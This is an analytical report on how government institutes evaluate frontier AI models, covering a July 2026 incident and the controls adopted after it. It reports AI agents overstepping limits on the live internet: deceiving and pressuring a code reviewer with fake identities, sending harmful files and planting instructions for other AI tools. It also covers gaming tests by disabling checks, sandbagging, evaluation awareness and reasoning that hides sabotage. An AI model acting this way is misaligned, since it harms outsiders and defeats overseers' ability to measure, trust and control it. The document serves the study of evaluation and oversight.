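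For decades, technology companies tested dangerous software in sealed environments. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) describes how security specialists began to question this practice after a series of accidents that summer. Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, argued that evaluators need to get models "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". His company sells such tests, and its own configuration errors had let models reach real systems, so he has a stake in the debate. But he is right that online tests are more realistic, because attackers won't cut their own models off from the internet. According to Help Net Security, the NCSC's Peter Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027, and anyone who downloads such a model can connect it to the internet.

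### The incident of July 2026

In late July the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using 122 runs across seven models. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools, and UK AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking requests. UK AISI later found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs.

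| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused the code. The agent also sent harmful files and deceptive messages to other people, and tried to plant instructions for other people's AI programming tools. One member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it only in a secure environment. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that several attempts nearly succeeded and that human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, stopped them.

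The first actions took place on 25 July, but UK AISI did not notice until the morning of 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. General security monitoring caught the problem because UK AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself. The agents used a connection that UK AISI had given them, so they had not broken out of their sandbox.

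UK AISI accepted part of the blame. Errors in some prompts had led agents to believe that they had to go beyond the task's intended scope to solve it, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. These mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour, because agents did the same in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praised the institute's technical report but asked why the institute had run such a test without better live monitoring and internet controls four days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. The criticism is fair, since UK AISI conceded that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

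Developers and their contractors had similar accidents. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic found three cases in more than 141,000 test runs, and that an OpenAI model tested by Irregular attacked a real website that had the same name as a fictional target.

The open connection also made the July results harder to interpret. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts and files it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. If they had been, 9 runs out of 43 would give a 95% interval of about 11% to 35% for how often Mythos 5 behaves this way on such tasks. The real uncertainty is larger because one agent's decision may have influenced several later runs. The internet also changes from day to day, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.

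### The pause and the new controls

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had made the three changes it had promised in August, with support from the NCSC:

- **Internet access.** UK AISI tightened its controls on what agents can reach. Its August plan was to build finer network controls into the cyber ranges and to require staff to justify internet access, which had been the default.
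- **Monitoring.** The new monitoring is meant to watch a test as it runs and to flag or block actions outside its scope.
- **Design.** Staff are to assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and to limit in advance what it could do. They also check that a task can be solved by the intended route.

The institute said it could now resume "most evaluation activity", so some tests presumably stayed on hold. Long hacking tests of the strongest models were running again by mid-November, when GPT-6.2 Astra attempted Zero Energy.

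UK AISI described the October changes as the first phase of the work. In August it had also promised to check its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed, and it was discussing an independent review with METR. The check matters to anyone who relies on the older results, because the institute previously had no monitoring designed to catch such behaviour.

Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that UK AISI decided to run its future evaluations without internet access. That is stricter than the August commitment, which allowed access where staff could justify it.

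UK AISI may not be entirely free to choose whether its tests have internet access. On 31 August, Anthropic said it would require outside organisations that test its models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep those models in isolated systems with no internet access by default (Dey, *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*). ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that testers must also monitor runs continuously and establish whether a task is impossible. These precautions are sensible, but if they apply to government evaluators, a developer is now setting a test condition that can lower its own model's score, which would suit a company that wants to stay below a safety threshold.

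### What does an offline test miss?

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, so being offline can't have lowered its success rate. Internet access might have made those runs faster or cheaper.

The restriction matters more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time. Sol may have lacked the skill, or it may have needed a tool or documentation that an attacker could have found online in minutes. The Astra models built or repaired their own tools, so they may have depended less on outside help. If so, the jump from no successes to a perfect record would partly reflect self-sufficiency, and the difference between the models might be smaller for an attacker with normal internet access.

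Moving tests offline also makes it harder to track progress over time. UK AISI says internet access had been standard in its cyber testing, so its spring 2026 results probably came from models with internet access. Comparing those scores with the offline scores of newer models could make progress look slower than it was. The institute can avoid this by rerunning older models offline, much as it did when it ran Sol and both Astra models on the same offline network.

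### What can a simulated internet stand in for?

UK AISI's September study of GPT-6 Astra used a different substitute for live access. The institute tested whether the model would attack software outside the scope of its task, as Mythos 5 had done in July, but this time the projects, accounts and people were all simulated. UK AISI ran the study before Astra's release in early September, while its highest-risk tests were still paused. Simulation therefore let it keep studying the behaviour without endangering anyone.

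Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 6.3% of the time, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks when UK AISI gave it clearer instructions that limited the task to a list of local systems.

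The percentages are consistent with 14, 3 and 0 attacks in 48 runs of each model. If those counts are right and the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between Astra and Sol less than 1% of the time. The gap between Sol and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance.

Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* explains that UK AISI first gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task. The 29.2% therefore measures how often Astra does this after the legitimate approaches have failed, not how often it would in ordinary use. If, hypothetically, one hacking task in ten reached that point, the rate across all such tasks would be about 3%.

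Anthropic's study of the July incident shows how much a run's starting point matters. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from a particular point in the original transcript, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. In the July test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action of any kind in only 9 of 43 runs, but most of the 43 may never have reached a similar point.

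How well a simulation replaces the internet depends on what the model would use the internet for. Software packages and documentation are easy to replace because a local copy works almost as well as the original. But the server that supplies the copies still needs protection. According to SC Media, OpenAI's models got out of their test through an unknown flaw in such a server before the Hugging Face break-in.

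People are much harder to simulate. In the Astra study, the model deceived a simulated reviewer into approving malicious code, but a real reviewer rejected it in July. The share of attacks completed depends partly on how suspicious evaluators make the simulated reviewer. The study is therefore better evidence of what Astra will attempt than of how often it would succeed against real people.

The simulated supervisor may have affected the results too. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A real supervisor could have refused. The set-up is more like an agent running unattended than one that a person is supervising.

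Simulations are also limited to situations their designers think of. Before July, UK AISI had not expected agents to use their internet access against real people, so it would have had little reason to build a simulated project with reviewers for them to deceive. It could design the September study because it had learned from the accident what to look for. The institute acknowledged this limit, writing that spotting failures that earlier models had not shown "remains an urgent and open technical question".

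UK AISI said the study's main limitation was that a model may behave differently if it notices signs of a simulation. The institute's follow-up work on Mythos 5, published on 23 October, provides some evidence on this. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that staff gave the model a summary of its actions so far and let it continue. They then edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the model attacked just as often.

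How Mythos 5 behaves towards a supposedly simulated target may therefore be a reasonable guide to how it behaves towards a real one. But the model often reasoned, wrongly, that its targets were simulated, so it may have disregarded the correction. The experiment also tested only one model on one kind of decision, and Astra might respond differently.

### Between open and closed

Evaluators can allow some connections and block the rest. On 16 October CAISI and two other American agencies published voluntary practices for testing highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies recommend a strict *allowlist*, a list of the only addresses an agent may reach, with traffic passing through a monitored gateway. They also suggest decoys that raise an alarm if an agent gets somewhere it shouldn't.

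An allowlist could restore much of what is lost when a test runs offline. If the gateway let agents download approved tools but not post or send anything, evaluators could learn whether Sol had failed on Zero Energy because it lacked a tool. Outsiders would face far less risk than they did in July.

Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* summarises a proposal to widen access in stages. Evaluators would start with simulated networks, then move on to authorised targets containing decoy data. They would let agents reach outside systems only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list of destinations and human approval for certain actions. Authorised targets could also make tests of deception more realistic. Many companies already test their staff with fake phishing emails. An evaluator could similarly recruit people who agree to be contacted by an agent at an unannounced time. Volunteers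 who expect an approach may be more suspicious than strangers, so the test would probably understate the agent's success rate.

Live monitoring also complicates scoring. If a monitor stops a run when an agent tries to leave the permitted area, evaluators can't know whether the agent would have solved the task legitimately. Counting the run as a failure could understate the model's skill, but leaving it out would hide the attempt to leave. Evaluators can avoid both errors by publishing the number of stopped runs beside the success rate.

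## What if the model cheats or recognises the test?

Scoring is harder still when a model breaks a test's rules and gets the right answer. Such cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, while *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, makes it look less capable. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, doesn't change a score by itself, but the model may then act differently from how it would in ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it expects a simulation to have no consequences.

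### What counts as cheating?

Evaluators can say a model cheated without proving that it was dishonest. In December 2025 Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, defined cheating for CAISI as exploiting a gap between what evaluators want a task to measure and how the task works. CAISI's *Background*, part of the same write-up, explains that an unintended solution spoils the measurement whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule.

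CAISI searched its old test records and found two kinds of cheating. In *solution contamination*, the model gets hold of the answer. GPT-5, for example, downloaded an online walkthrough of a hacking challenge and searched it for the hidden text. In *grader gaming*, the model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. When CAISI asked OpenAI's o4-mini to fix a bug that was causing a program to fail a check, the model disabled the check.

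Successful cheating accounted for at least 0.3% of runs on the hacking benchmark Cybench and about the same share on SWE-Bench Verified. The figure was 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where several models crashed a server without using the flaw they were supposed to exploit. These averages can understate the effect on a single model. All five cases of grader gaming on SWE-Bench Verified came from o4-mini, and they raised its score by one percentage point.

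UK AISI counted attempts to cheat rather than successes, so its figures are higher. In July 2026 its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking tests without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If each model had about 475 runs, chance could explain the differences between the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. The true rates may be higher, because the language model UK AISI used to find attempts may have missed some.

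UK AISI saw no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. CAISI cites a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic that found one, using versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly. The two results may be compatible, since a stronger model needs shortcuts less when an honest solution exists. In UK AISI's most extreme case, the task was also impossible, because staff had misconfigured it, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems.

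Failed attempts to cheat can lower a score by using up the token budget. CAISI found that all 14 models it checked on Cybench had tried to guess an answer at least once, and none guessed correctly. Successful cheating is a bigger worry for readers of published results. UK AISI says its staff manually review transcripts for every capability evaluation it publishes, and that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated the results. That assurance is useful, but reviewers could have missed cheating they didn't recognise.

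### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon*, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

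METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the horizon under two other rules. The choice of rule matters a lot. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at very long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the invented example | METR's estimate for Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 4 of 10 (40%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
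| Left out | 4 of 6 (67%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | 8 of 10 (80%) | over 270 hours | – |

At 40%, the model scores below 50% on these tasks, so its horizon is shorter than the tasks. At 67% or 80%, it scores above 50%, so its horizon is longer. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day. The two higher estimates therefore depend on extending a curve well past the evidence. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work.

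Counting cheating as failure probably understates Sol's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if METR had closed the loopholes. Leaving out the runs where it cheated overstates its ability if Sol cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't otherwise do. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting the runs as successes gives credit for the wrong skill, since extracting a hidden answer may take some hacking ability but is little evidence of programming ability.

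Sol's rank among other models also depends on the rule. At 11.3 hours it was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview, while 270 hours would have put it far ahead of both. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but without a robust measurement of its own, it had to rely partly on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

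### Can models recognise a test?

Li and colleagues, two of whom work at UK AISI, gave 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them which were tests. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each closed developer did best.

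This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they normally think about it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports UK AISI's results from the Opus 4.6 system card. When asked, the model identified tests correctly 80% of the time, but it disclosed awareness of them unprompted in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor had identified 72% and disclosed awareness in 11%. An evaluator who relied on models to mention the test would have concluded that awareness was falling, even though the newer model was better at recognising tests.

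The evidence is less clear on how much this awareness changes what models do. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being in a test, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests noticeably more often in one setting than the other, and another in which awareness in the written reasoning had little effect on behaviour. It also cites evidence that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. If so, there is more reason to doubt results about good behaviour than scores for hacking or programming.

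In April 2026, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported no spontaneous sabotage by any of four Claude models in 297 scenarios where the model worked as a research agent inside an AI company. When prompted to, all four could reliably tell the scenarios from real use, so UK AISI could not rule out that they behaved well because they recognised a test.

The clean result does rule out some possibilities. Suppose a model sabotages research whenever it thinks nobody is testing it, and mistakes only 2% of test scenarios for real work. We would expect it to commit sabotage in about six of 297 scenarios, and it would have less than a 1% chance of committing none. A model that misbehaves only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it is much harder to catch, because a test may never make it that certain. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*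 (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

### Could a model hide what it can do?

A model that recognised a capability test could in principle fail it on purpose. UK AISI staff searched data from past test runs for overt signs of this and found none, according to an AISI update on its sandbagging research. They did find some evaluation awareness and some *soft refusals*, in which a model avoids a task without openly declining it.

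How reassuring this is depends on whether staff would have noticed any sandbagging. UK AISI tested that in an auditing game, with results published in December 2025. One team prepared five models, training two of them to underperform on certain tests, and a second team had to identify those two. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that after 160 person-hours the second team had classified one of the five models correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two or three right on average. The team suspected all three honest models and cleared one of the two sandbaggers, which it recommended as the only model fit for release.

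The team had relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. *Probes*, which look for signs of deception in a model's activations, indicated the right answer more often, but they gave false alarms and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. In a second round, the team had another 80 hours and could train the models. It caught the sandbagger it had missed but cleared the one it had caught before, and finished with two right out of five.

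Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct worked example from a test restored full performance on that test in both underperforming models. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether the model was deceiving its testers, though it hardly matters to an evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do.

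Both sandbaggers came from the same base model, and only one team of three or four people tried to detect them, so the game can't give a general detection rate. Real sandbagging could be easier to spot, because a model not trained to sandbag would probably have to reason about when and how to underperform. It could also be harder to remove with training. The safest conclusion is that searching transcripts can rule out clumsy sandbagging but not sandbagging that someone deliberately built into the model.

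### Are governments well placed to apply the remedies?

Reading transcripts works better against cheating than against sandbagging, because cheating usually involves an action that shows up in the transcript. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three language models check each transcript against a list of known tricks, and staff review what they flag. The models were more reliable when they were given the intended solution. This gives a government evaluator an advantage on its own held-out tests, since nobody else has the solutions. The evaluator can also use models from several companies, which reduces the risk that a reviewing model is biased towards its own developer's models.

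Developers can review transcripts on a much larger scale. After its models broke into real organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. Neither government body has reported a review close to that size. But the public has to rely on Anthropic's account of what Claude found in Claude's own transcripts.

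Evaluators can also remove opportunities to cheat. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says the centre decided in late 2025 to run its coding tests entirely offline and to limit internet access in its hacking tests to installing software and visiting approved sites. CAISI also rewrote unclear rules, including one that forbade models to look up any further information about a flaw, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the program and inspect its code. Rules that are too strict can hide real ability, so evaluators need to judge how an attacker would work, which government security staff should be good at. UK AISI allowed open internet access until July 2026, which is another reason not to compare its hacking scores directly with CAISI's.

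More realistic tests make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. Developers are better placed to build such tests because they have records of how customers and their own staff use their models, while a government evaluator has to imitate that use from outside. After UK AISI improved the software around its alignment tests in 2025, models could no longer reliably distinguish ordinary tasks run in that software from real use. They could still recognise the alignment tests, because the situations themselves looked like tests. Small details can also reveal the evaluator. In another experiment, an open-source agent in a UK AISI sandbox worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators, despite precautions.

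A model's raw reasoning is valuable evidence that its developer can always read, but UK AISI lacked full access to it for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. When UK AISI had Mythos Preview take over tasks in which another model had already begun sabotage, Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time. In 65% of those cases, its reasoning didn't match what it told the user, so someone who saw only the output could have missed the sabotage.

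But a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to cheating. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the violation in 40% of cases. Asking the models afterwards didn't work well either, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. A developer can also make this evidence less useful for everyone by penalising a model for writing down bad intentions, because the model may learn to stop writing them down. METR praised OpenAI for not training Sol this way, but an outside evaluator can't stop a company from doing so.

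The most effective remedy for sandbagging is to train the model on a worked example, but this requires access that developers often don't give to outsiders. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that probes also require access that outsiders often lack. Governments can therefore use both methods freely on open-weight models, but not on the most capable models, which are closed.

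Governments are better placed than developers to report scores under several scoring rules. This needs no special access, only a record of which runs involved cheating and a willingness to publish more than one number. In Sol's case, a developer might prefer 270 hours for its customers or 11.3 hours for its safety threshold, but a government evaluator has less reason to favour either. It could publish the strict score as its main result and add how many further runs reached the goal by cheating. Those extra runs deserve attention in a hacking test because breaking into the wrong machine still demonstrates hacking ability.

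## How should policymakers weigh caveats about controlled tests?

Government evaluators usually publish a result together with the reasons it might mislead. Help Net Security lists at least eight of UK AISI's caveats about Zero Energy, the simulated company network that two OpenAI models broke into. A long list mostly reflects how candid the evaluator was, so policymakers shouldn't conclude from the number of caveats that a test was worthless. A developer's announcement may have no caveats simply because the developer didn't describe its test conditions.

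It is more useful to work through the caveats in four steps:

1. State the exact claim, including the model, the conditions and the number of attempts.
2. Decide whether each caveat makes the result too high, too low or just less certain.
3. Ask whether the caveat matters to the decision in hand.
4. Compare the cost of acting on the result with the cost of waiting.

### Turning a headline into a claim

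UK AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, obtained one administrator's password hash in 12 of 12 runs on one simulated network. The model started without a login but with more access to internal servers than UK AISI intended, and no security team was defending the network. This finding is narrower than the statement that AI can now hack well-defended companies, which is too vague to act on. The narrower claim already includes most of the caveats, and few people would dispute it. People disagree about how far it applies to other networks and to attackers in ordinary conditions.

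For a forecast about real companies, the missing security team makes the measured success rate too high and the capped token budget makes it too low. These errors don't necessarily cancel out. If a model already succeeds every time, more tokens can't raise its success rate, but a good security team could lower it a lot.

Other caveats could mean that a test either overstates or understates the danger. Zero Energy had no cloud services, for example, which could have made it easier or harder to attack than a typical company. That is a reason to be less confident in a forecast, but not a reason to lower it. UK AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so the test may understate the danger from skilled people who use them.

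The caveat that safeguards were disabled shows why the third step is needed. It is crucial to someone deciding whether OpenAI should release the model, since customers get the version with safeguards on. It matters much less to a hospital deciding how quickly to patch its computers, because the hospital has to prepare for attackers who find a jailbreak or who later download an open-weight model of similar ability and remove its safeguards.

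### Why does one success count for more than one failure?

The models had to obtain a 128-bit password hash, which a random guess would get right about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries. A single correct answer therefore shows that the model could obtain the hash under the test conditions, unless the answer had leaked.

One successful run proves that a model can do a task, but a failed run rules out very few of the set-ups someone might try. This matters because an attacker needs to find only one that works. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but OpenAI had nearly tripled the same model's score on a set of puzzle games by changing two settings. Nobody knows whether a similar change would have helped Sol on Zero Energy.

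A model's failure on a test is more informative when evaluators have made many attempts, used generous budgets and several scaffolds, and checked that the score has stopped rising. Even then, the failure supports a claim such as "a skilled team spent a month on this and didn't succeed", which is weaker than "the model can't do it".

A single success also shows little about how often a model would succeed. Kimi K3 completed the full attack in The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, which showed that it could be done, but the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. Knowing that success is possible may be enough for a policymaker worried about one determined attacker, but an insurer setting prices needs to know the rate.

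If a company says its filters block all requests for help with biological weapons, one successful jailbreak disproves the claim. A thousand failed jailbreaks don't prove it, because testers can't try every possible prompt.

### An invented example of costs

Suppose an official wants to know whether a finding like the one from Zero Energy carries over to defended networks. The numbers here are invented. The official thinks there is a 50% chance that a model could get into such a network from outside and, if it did, a 40% chance that it could avoid the defenders long enough to do serious damage. The chance of both is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. If the finding carries over, the loss will be 20 units, so the expected loss is 4 units.

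A precaution that would prevent the whole loss is therefore worth taking at a cost of 1 unit but not at a cost of 10. More generally, let p be the probability that the finding carries over, L the loss if it does, and r the share of the loss that the precaution prevents. The precaution is worth its cost C when

C < p × L × r.

Suppose a harm would cause a loss of 20 units, and either of two precautions would fully prevent it. The first costs 1 unit and is worth taking if the probability of the harm, p, is above 5%. The second costs 10 units and is worth taking if p is above 50%. Two experts who put p at 10% and 40% disagree strongly about the test, but both should take the first precaution and reject the second. They need to settle their argument about the caveats only if the answer could move p past one of these thresholds.

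Under the formula, a 20% chance of losing 20 units is no worse than a certain loss of 4. A government may reasonably accept a certain loss of more than 4 to avoid that risk if it couldn't recover from losing 20.

The official could also wait for a better test. Suppose the new test is free and conclusive, but if the finding carries over, there is a 25% chance that the loss happens before the test is finished. The table shows the expected cost of each choice, in units.

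| Choice | Precaution costing 1 unit | Precaution costing 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution now | 1 | 10 |
| Never take it | 4 | 4 |
| Wait for the test, then decide | 1.15 | 2.5 |

Policymakers should take the less disruptive precaution now and wait before deciding on the more disruptive one. The same evidence can therefore justify urgent patching without justifying a halt to a model's release. A halt deprives customers of the model, including security teams that would use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. It may also prevent only part of the harm, because rival developers could soon release something similar.

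OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November despite rating its cyber ability "Critical", as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The launch was defensible if the public version's safeguards work well, but Zero Energy provides no evidence about them. A government that wanted to challenge the release would have learned more from testing those safeguards.

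A halt could still be right in other cases. If the loss in the example were 60 units instead of 20, the expected loss would be 12, and the expensive precaution would be worth taking if no better test was coming.

### What the NCSC did after Zero Energy

The NCSC accepted that the test didn't prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, but still told organisations to act. Peter Haigh responded to the test in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Help Net Security reports that he advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

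Reviewing a risk analysis might take a few days of staff time, so even a small chance that its conclusions have changed justifies the review. Some of Haigh's other advice costs more. He wants organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, which can mean paying people to work at night and accepting that hurried updates will occasionally break something. He also wants them to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor. That is easy for a company with a forgotten web server, but much harder for one whose main booking system is twenty years old.

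According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh acknowledged that none of the advice was new but said it had become more urgent. Familiar advice is easier to justify because backups, passkeys and better monitoring also protect against human attackers, so they are useful even if the finding from Zero Energy doesn't carry over. In the invented example, a precaution that cost 10 units but prevented 7 units of losses from ordinary break-ins would have a net cost of only 3, which is less than the expected loss.

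Zero Energy supports some of this advice better than the rest. The models started with access to internal servers and took over an administrator's account, which is good reason to protect such accounts and to plan for an intruder who is already inside. The test provides little evidence for removing systems from the internet, because the router fault let the models bypass the internet-facing machines.

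The NCSC had other reasons for that advice and was worried before the test. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* covered the agency's annual report on 3 November, four weeks before UK AISI published its result. The report said that a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure using AI-powered malware was highly likely by 2028. Because officials already held that view, their advice needed little support from the Zero Energy result.

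### The letter to the Prime Minister

UK AISI's directors expressed a much less certain judgement when they wrote to Andy Burnham on 29 November about the possibility that AI systems will increasingly build their own successors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

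This is a forecast, not a test result, but its caveats can be sorted the same way. Inc. Russia reports that the letter drew on three years of the institute's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. According to the letter, Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher directed AI agents whose daily output equalled nearly six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

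The developers produced many of these figures and benefit from appearing to be ahead. Agents' working hours measure activity rather than output, so six days of agent work may produce much less than six days' worth of useful research. Both caveats suggest that the figures overstate progress.

Secrecy could make the evidence understate the pace of automation. Companies use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, so outsiders learn about new abilities late. But shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress, and so could models' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. UK AISI's *Technical primer*, published the day after the letter's date, likewise says that the pace of automation is uncertain and that progress could slow down or speed up.

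Burnham's response mostly imposed small burdens and could be reversed. 10 Downing Street announced that he had set up a Cabinet committee on AI, asked developers to be more open and to work with UK AISI on standards, and promised to seek an agreement among the G20 countries. The announcement included no order to stop training or releasing a model. This response seems right for a conclusion its authors called highly uncertain, although even a small burden may not be justified if the measure achieves little. In the invented example, voluntary standards that prevented 5% of the loss would be worth only 0.2 units.

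Two other measures in the same announcement did not result from the letter. Burnham ordered a review of every department's cyber defences after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he thought AI tools had enabled. The Budget had already provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

### Which decisions could CAISI's findings support?

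American officials who buy software would need different parts of CAISI's reports on Chinese models than officials who set export controls. In September 2025, CAISI found that a common jailbreak defeated DeepSeek's safeguards far more often than those of American models, which is directly relevant to a federal agency considering a DeepSeek model. The result is for an older model, and the agency could add its own filters, so the risk in practice may be lower. But comparable American models are easy to buy, so the agency would lose little by choosing one and can reasonably do so on moderate evidence.

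CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives more often. This finding has a political caveat, because American policy influenced the choice of subject, but that doesn't make the measurement wrong. The finding would matter a good deal to an agency that wanted a model to summarise Chinese news, but hardly at all to one that wanted help with spreadsheets.

Export controls on advanced chips are a much more expensive decision, and CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro is only part of the evidence needed. To decide whether to keep the controls, even an official who fully accepts the estimate would need to know how much shorter the lag would be without them, which CAISI did not measure.

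The combined lag would also mislead an official who wanted to know how soon criminals could download a model as good at hacking as today's best closed ones. That official needs a lag measured on hacking tests alone.

### Dropped caveats and false refutations

Caveats tend to disappear as a result passes from one writer to the next, as happened with the letter to the Prime Minister. Burnham read the phrase "remain highly uncertain" aloud to MPs. WSOC-TV, carrying an Associated Press report, wrote that the institute "believes, though is not certain". This is a stronger claim, because someone can be 90% confident without being certain. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* kept "could" but left out the uncertainty. Burnham's own office also left out the uncertainty in a press release that quoted him saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point".

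Coverage of Zero Energy left out caveats too. Engadget reported that the models had no guardrails against cyberattacks, but not that a router fault had given them extra access or that the network had no security team. Its readers could easily have concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in from outside and got past people trying to stop it. Mathur did explain the router fault, and quoted UK AISI's statement that attackers would still have to get past safeguards and security teams. He added that these barriers "may not meaningfully stop an attack". The test can't show whether he is right, because it included no safeguards or security team.

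The opposite error is to treat a caveat as if it disproved the result. The caveat that real companies have security teams only limits the Zero Energy result to organisations with weak monitoring. Many organisations don't have a good security team, and the NCSC thought the simulated network was probably better protected than many real ones.

Brand and Lambert's criticism of the benchmarks behind CAISI's eight-month estimate could lead readers to wrongly conclude that DeepSeek wasn't behind at all. Brand and Lambert didn't draw that conclusion themselves, and the independent index they cite also shows a gap.

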